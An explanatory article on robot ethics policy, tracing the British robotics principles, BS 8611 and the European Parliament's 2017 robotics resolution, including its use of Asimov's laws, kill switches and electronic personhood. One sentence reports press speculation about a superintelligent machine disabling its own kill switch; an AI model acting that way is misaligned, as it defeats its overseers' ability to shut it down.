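*Ethical principles of robotics* (Prescott and Szollosy, 2017) reports that the participants at Sheffield voted on fourteen proposed changes and adopted nine. They agreed unanimously that the principles should be amended "through a thorough and inclusive process". But Bryson argued that policy should be hard to change, and that any replacement should have at least as much government and expert effort behind it as the original. *Connection Science* published the 2011 text unchanged in 2017, and no official revision appears to have replaced it since.

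The principles' most practical legacy is BS 8611, the British Standards Institution (BSI) guide to the ethical design of robots. Boden and colleagues state that the 2016 edition incorporates the principles. Bryson noted at the time that it lists deception and anthropomorphism, the habit of treating things as human, among its hazards, which closely matches the fourth principle. BSI has since withdrawn that edition. The current one, *Robots and robotic devices*, dates from 27 March 2023. When BSI proposed the revision, it explained that new types of robot had brought new ethical hazards. The revision updated the parts that help users identify the risks.

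BSI describes the standard as guidance for designers, managers, operators and the firms that combine robots into larger systems. It covers a robot's whole life, and its "ethical hazards" include psychological and social harm as well as physical injury. A designer can work through a list of hazards and record what they did about each, and that record is easier to check than compliance with a general principle. Because the standard is guidance, it creates no legal duty by itself.

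Bryson claims that the British principles also influenced the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She describes its first five AI principles as essentially the British five in a slightly different order. That overstates the match, since by her own account the OECD replaced the rule on weapons with one on human wellbeing. The European Parliament borrowed more directly, reusing some of the British wording in its work on robots.

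## What did the European Parliament mean by citing Asimov's laws?

The European Parliament cited the Three Laws to say that the people who design, make and operate robots must follow the rules, however capable the machines become. It did not ask anyone to program the laws into a robot. The reason it gave was weak, and the sentence citing the laws had no legal force. The duties that a robot maker could act on are in an annex, which does not mention Asimov.

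Some journalists took the citation for a plan to use the laws. International Business Times said the drafters were turning to Asimov's rules in case a superintelligent machine disabled its own kill switch.

### How the wording changed

Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, drafted the text for the Legal Affairs Committee, which had set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Delvaux (2016) proposed in recital L of *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* that, until robots become self-aware, "if ever", Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at "the designers, producers and operators of robots", because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. Under this wording, the laws would presumably apply to a robot itself if it became self-aware.

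Committee members tabled two amendments to this recital in October 2016. Eleftherios Synadinos proposed deleting it. Therese Comodini Cachia and Michał Boni proposed dropping the condition about self-awareness and adding that the processes that give robots autonomy and the ability to learn should be "subjected to Asimov's laws". The European Parliament's list of amendments gives no reasons for either.

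Boni was also drafting an opinion for the Civil Liberties Committee. An early version, which the monitoring site Parltrack reproduces, would have put robots with "built-in autonomy and the possibility of self-learning" under "primary robotics laws". The final opinion calls for "robust conceptual laws or principles" instead, but its examples are that robots may not kill or harm humans and must obey them. These are rules for robots to follow, close to Asimov's first two laws, and the committee adopted them by 47 votes to none.

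The Legal Affairs Committee kept the phrase about self-learning but used it differently. In the version it adopted on 12 January 2017, the laws are directed at the people who design, make and operate robots, even if those robots have "built-in autonomy and self-learning". Delvaux (2017), in *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, does not explain the change. It looks like a compromise. Comodini Cachia and Boni got the self-awareness condition removed and self-learning added to the recital, but the committee did not adopt their demand that the processes themselves obey Asimov's laws. The result is firmer than the draft, since the laws are still directed at a robot's makers even if it learns or one day becomes self-aware.

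The full European Parliament did not change the wording on Asimov's laws. The recital's letter changed to T in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) only because members had deleted an earlier recital about lost jobs and a possible tax on robots' work.

Sources give different counts for the vote on 16 February. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, on its online legislative observatory, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income provided for in robotics report* gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The totals also differ, so one set of figures may be for a vote on part of the text. Both counts exceed 376 of the 751 seats, the absolute majority that a European Parliament press release said the request would need. Delvaux was still unhappy with the result and blamed a "coalition of the right" for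 refusing an open debate.

### A weak argument for a sound conclusion

A footnote to recital T quotes the laws and cites their source as "Runaround, 1943", though the story was published in 1942. The draft had also misnamed the story "Runabout". The footnote lists the Zeroth Law last, as number 0, but does not mention that it outranks the others or comes from a much later book.

More seriously, the Parliament did not rewrite the laws to suit people instead of robots. Read literally, a Second Law directed at producers would require a robot company to obey anyone who gave it an order, and a Third Law would require the company to protect its own existence. The laws make sense for people only after somebody turns them into duties about robots, such as a duty to fit an emergency stop. South Korea's standards agency had done this in 2010, but Recital T leaves it to the reader.

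The argument about machine code doesn't support the conclusion either. If nobody can turn a rule into code, it may bind no one. And a rule that is easy to code can still be a duty on a manufacturer. For example, an engineer can program a top speed of one metre per second in a line or two, and a regulator can still punish a company for leaving it out. Whether a rule can be coded affects how a designer complies with it, but not whether the designer has to. The Parliament gave a better reason elsewhere in the resolution, noting that under current law a robot cannot itself be liable for damage.

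Nathalie Nevejans, a legal scholar at the Université d'Artois, criticised the recital while it was still a draft, in a study that the Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned. Nevejans (2016), in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, argues that Asimov made the laws vague for the sake of his plots, so they cannot serve as legal principles whether or not they can be coded. Nevejans also calls the recital a "misinterpretation", because the laws governed only the robots and "were never intended for humanity".

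The first objection is the stronger one, because a parliament that borrows a deliberately vague rule has to make it precise, and this one did not. The second matters less, since a parliament may address a borrowed rule to someone new, and Asimov had compared the laws to the demands people make of a knife, which only the knife's maker can meet. Nevejans also objected that the draft treated robot self-awareness too calmly, and wanted strict controls on any research that might produce it. The condition about self-awareness was dropped soon after Nevejans finished the study, but nothing in the committee's papers links the two events.

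The claim about code is now out of date in one respect. Engineers can give a robot rules in ordinary language, because a language model can interpret them without anyone defining "harm" in code. In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind tested such sets of rules, called robot constitutions, on AI models of the kind that control robots. Their benchmark, ASIMOV, was built partly from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. A model had to judge whether behaviour in a given situation was desirable. With the best constitution, which the researchers had generated automatically, its judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written constitutions or none.

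This is still about one mismatch in every six judgments, and judging a described situation correctly is different from moving safely around a real kitchen. But the experiment shows that written rules can influence a robot's choices, so the claim that Asimov's laws "cannot be converted into machine code" is a poor basis for policy. This influence does not make the robot responsible for following the rules. The developers chose the model and the method that produced the rules, and a company that sells the robot decides whether one mismatch in six is good enough.

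### The annexed code and licences

The resolution's annex contains a "Charter on Robotics", with a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model "licences" for designers and users. The engineers' code is voluntary. The licences are lists of instructions that begin with "You", not permits in the usual sense, since the annex creates no body to issue or withdraw them.

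Several of the instructions are specific enough to check. Under its licence, a designer should:

- fit obvious kill switches
- make it possible to reconstruct how the robot reached a decision
- make sure that people can tell they are dealing with a robot
- get a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment.

Much of the wording comes from earlier attempts to replace Asimov's laws. The engineers' code should treat "humans, not robots, as the responsible agents", which is almost exactly how the second British principle opens. The designers' licence calls robots products that people should design "using processes which ensure their safety and security". The third British principle is nearly identical, but has "assure" instead of "ensure". The licence adds that an engineer "may not deploy a robot without safeguarding the safety, efficacy and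 reversibility" of the system. Murphy and Woods's first law also begins with a human who may not deploy a robot without meeting a condition.

Murphy and Woods made the condition the highest legal and professional standards, which a court could look up. The licence instead names three qualities and sets no required level for any of them. Reversibility is the most original of the three. The engineers' code calls for a model of which actions the robot can undo, and how. Such a model would help a robot restore a file it had moved, but it could not undo an injury to a patient the robot had dropped.

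The Parliament credits neither the British group nor Murphy and Woods for the borrowed phrases, which probably came through its own technology assessment service, STOA. According to a recital, STOA's Scientific Foresight Unit helped to draw up the charter. The resolution also cites a STOA study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, which combine computing with physical machinery. The study dates from May 2016, the same month as Delvaux's draft, which already contained the borrowed phrases.

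The code does not name Asimov but still shows his influence. Its principles for researchers include "robots should act in the best interests of humans" and "robots should not harm a human". Both describe how robots should act, but researchers are the ones who must follow them. In place of the Second Law, the users' licence gives people a right to expect a robot to do the tasks it was explicitly designed for. It also forbids users to turn a robot into a weapon, with no exception for national security, but does not forbid manufacturers to build robot weapons.

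Nevejans thought that putting such different texts into one charter without legal force left it unclear whom they bound. Winfield was more positive. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), he regretted that most headlines were about "personhood" for robots and called the code of conduct the most important recommendation. He had helped write the British principles that the code borrows from, so his approval is unsurprising, but he was right about its usefulness to designers, since an engineer can follow the instruction to fit a kill switch without waiting for a law.

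### From tools to electronic persons

The headlines about personhood came from the resolution's passages on liability, which are harder to reconcile with recital T. The committee had toned these passages down considerably from the draft before the final vote.

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws | Directed at people until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Directed at people, for self-learning robots too |
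| Robots as tools | Autonomy makes ordinary liability rules insufficient; new rules should focus on the machine's own responsibility | Autonomy raises the question of whether ordinary rules are sufficient or the liability of "various actors" needs new ones |
| Robots that learn | More autonomy means less responsibility for other parties; longer education means more for the "teacher" | More autonomy and longer training both mean more responsibility for the trainer |
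| Electronic persons | A status with "specific rights and obligations" | A status "in the long run", with responsibility for damage and no mention of rights |

The change in the third row is close to a reversal. The draft would have let a manufacturer reduce its share of the blame by making a robot more autonomous, whereas paragraph 56 of the resolution increases the trainer's responsibility as the robot's autonomy grows. The same paragraph states that responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot "at least at the present stage", so the resolution still contains a condition similar to the "if ever" that members removed from the Asimov recital.

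Recital AB states that the more autonomous robots are, the less people can consider them "simple tools" in somebody else's hands. The British principles had called robots tools without qualification. According to Parltrack, members held a separate roll-call vote on this recital, which stayed in the text. The recital does not contradict paragraph 56, because a person can lose control of a machine and still be responsible for it, perhaps even for that reason. A dog's owner, for example, can have to pay when it bites someone, even though the dog is not a simple tool in the owner's hands. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody can trace the harm to a particular person's mistake, for example because the robot taught itself the dangerous habit. Paragraph 56 states that such habits should not be confused with the results of training, but it does not specify who is responsible for them.

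The Parliament asked for a study of electronic personhood but did not endorse the idea. In paragraph 59, it asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" the implications of several options when assessing a future law. These include compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Point (f) is a long-term option, a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots as electronic persons responsible for making good the damage they cause. The phrase about the long term was already in the committee's version of 12 January, according to Genethique's *European Parliament*, an article on a bioethics campaign site.

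Suppose a hospital robot breaks a patient's hip and nobody can establish why. If the robot were an electronic person, the patient could claim against it, but a robot has no money of its own. The compensation would have to come from an insurer or a fund, and so from the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid in. Point (c) of the same paragraph would let contributors limit their own liability in return. For the patient, the new status would therefore add a defendant without adding any money, and the people behind the robot might end up owing less. (Delvaux's draft had gone further and imagined payments to robots for their services, which would have gone into the fund.)

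### The case against robot personality

Nevejans had already used much of this argument against the draft. If a human acts for the electronic person, as humans act for a company, the status is an elaborate fiction that achieves nothing. If no human does, a machine without consciousness or a will of its own would have to take part in legal life, which Nevejans considered impossible. Insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

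Nevejans also asked whether a farm robot could demand leave, or a care robot a salary. This argument is weaker, because the law can give an entity some rights and duties without giving it all of them. Companies, for example, can own property but have no right to retire. The final resolution also dropped the draft's reference to robots' rights. Neither point weakens the argument about insurance.

Nevejans rejected Asimov's laws but proposed something rather like them. One of the study's principles is that a human should always be able to make a robot obey. If an order could endanger the user or others, the robot should first give a warning, and it should have an "absolute veto" where third parties could be in danger. This is the Second Law with a narrower exception, because the robot may let a user take a risk after warning them, while Asimov's robot must protect people even from their own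 choices. Another principle gives patients the right to refuse a robot's care. Both principles improve on Asimov's laws, but the rule about orders still needs a robot that can recognise danger and a designer who is responsible for whether it does.

In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, ethics and other fields, including Nevejans, sent the Commission an open letter against electronic personality. They said the proposal was based on an overestimate of what even the most advanced robots could do and on an image of robots distorted by science fiction. They also rejected the comparison with companies, arguing that a company has people who represent and direct it. Defenders of the idea replied that legal personality is a practical device, that companies had acquired it without becoming human, and that nobody was proposing human rights for machines. This answers the objection that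 the status would put robots on a level with people, but it does not explain why a victim would be better off suing a robot than claiming from an insurer.

### What became of the request

The Commission never proposed the directive on robotics that the Parliament had asked for. The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics* points out that EU laws on machinery and product safety already applied to robots. The Parliament itself abandoned the idea of electronic persons in October 2020, when it adopted a resolution on civil liability for AI. It now held that any change to the law should start by making clear that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

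Later EU legislation has taken the same approach. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages, puts its duties on the people and organisations that develop, supply or use AI systems. In 2022 the Commission also proposed a directive on AI liability that would have made it easier for victims to prove fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. Recital T said in 2017 that the makers of self-learning robots had to follow the rules, and the directive gives part of that idea legal force. None of the directive, the AI Act and the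 abandoned liability proposal mentions Asimov.
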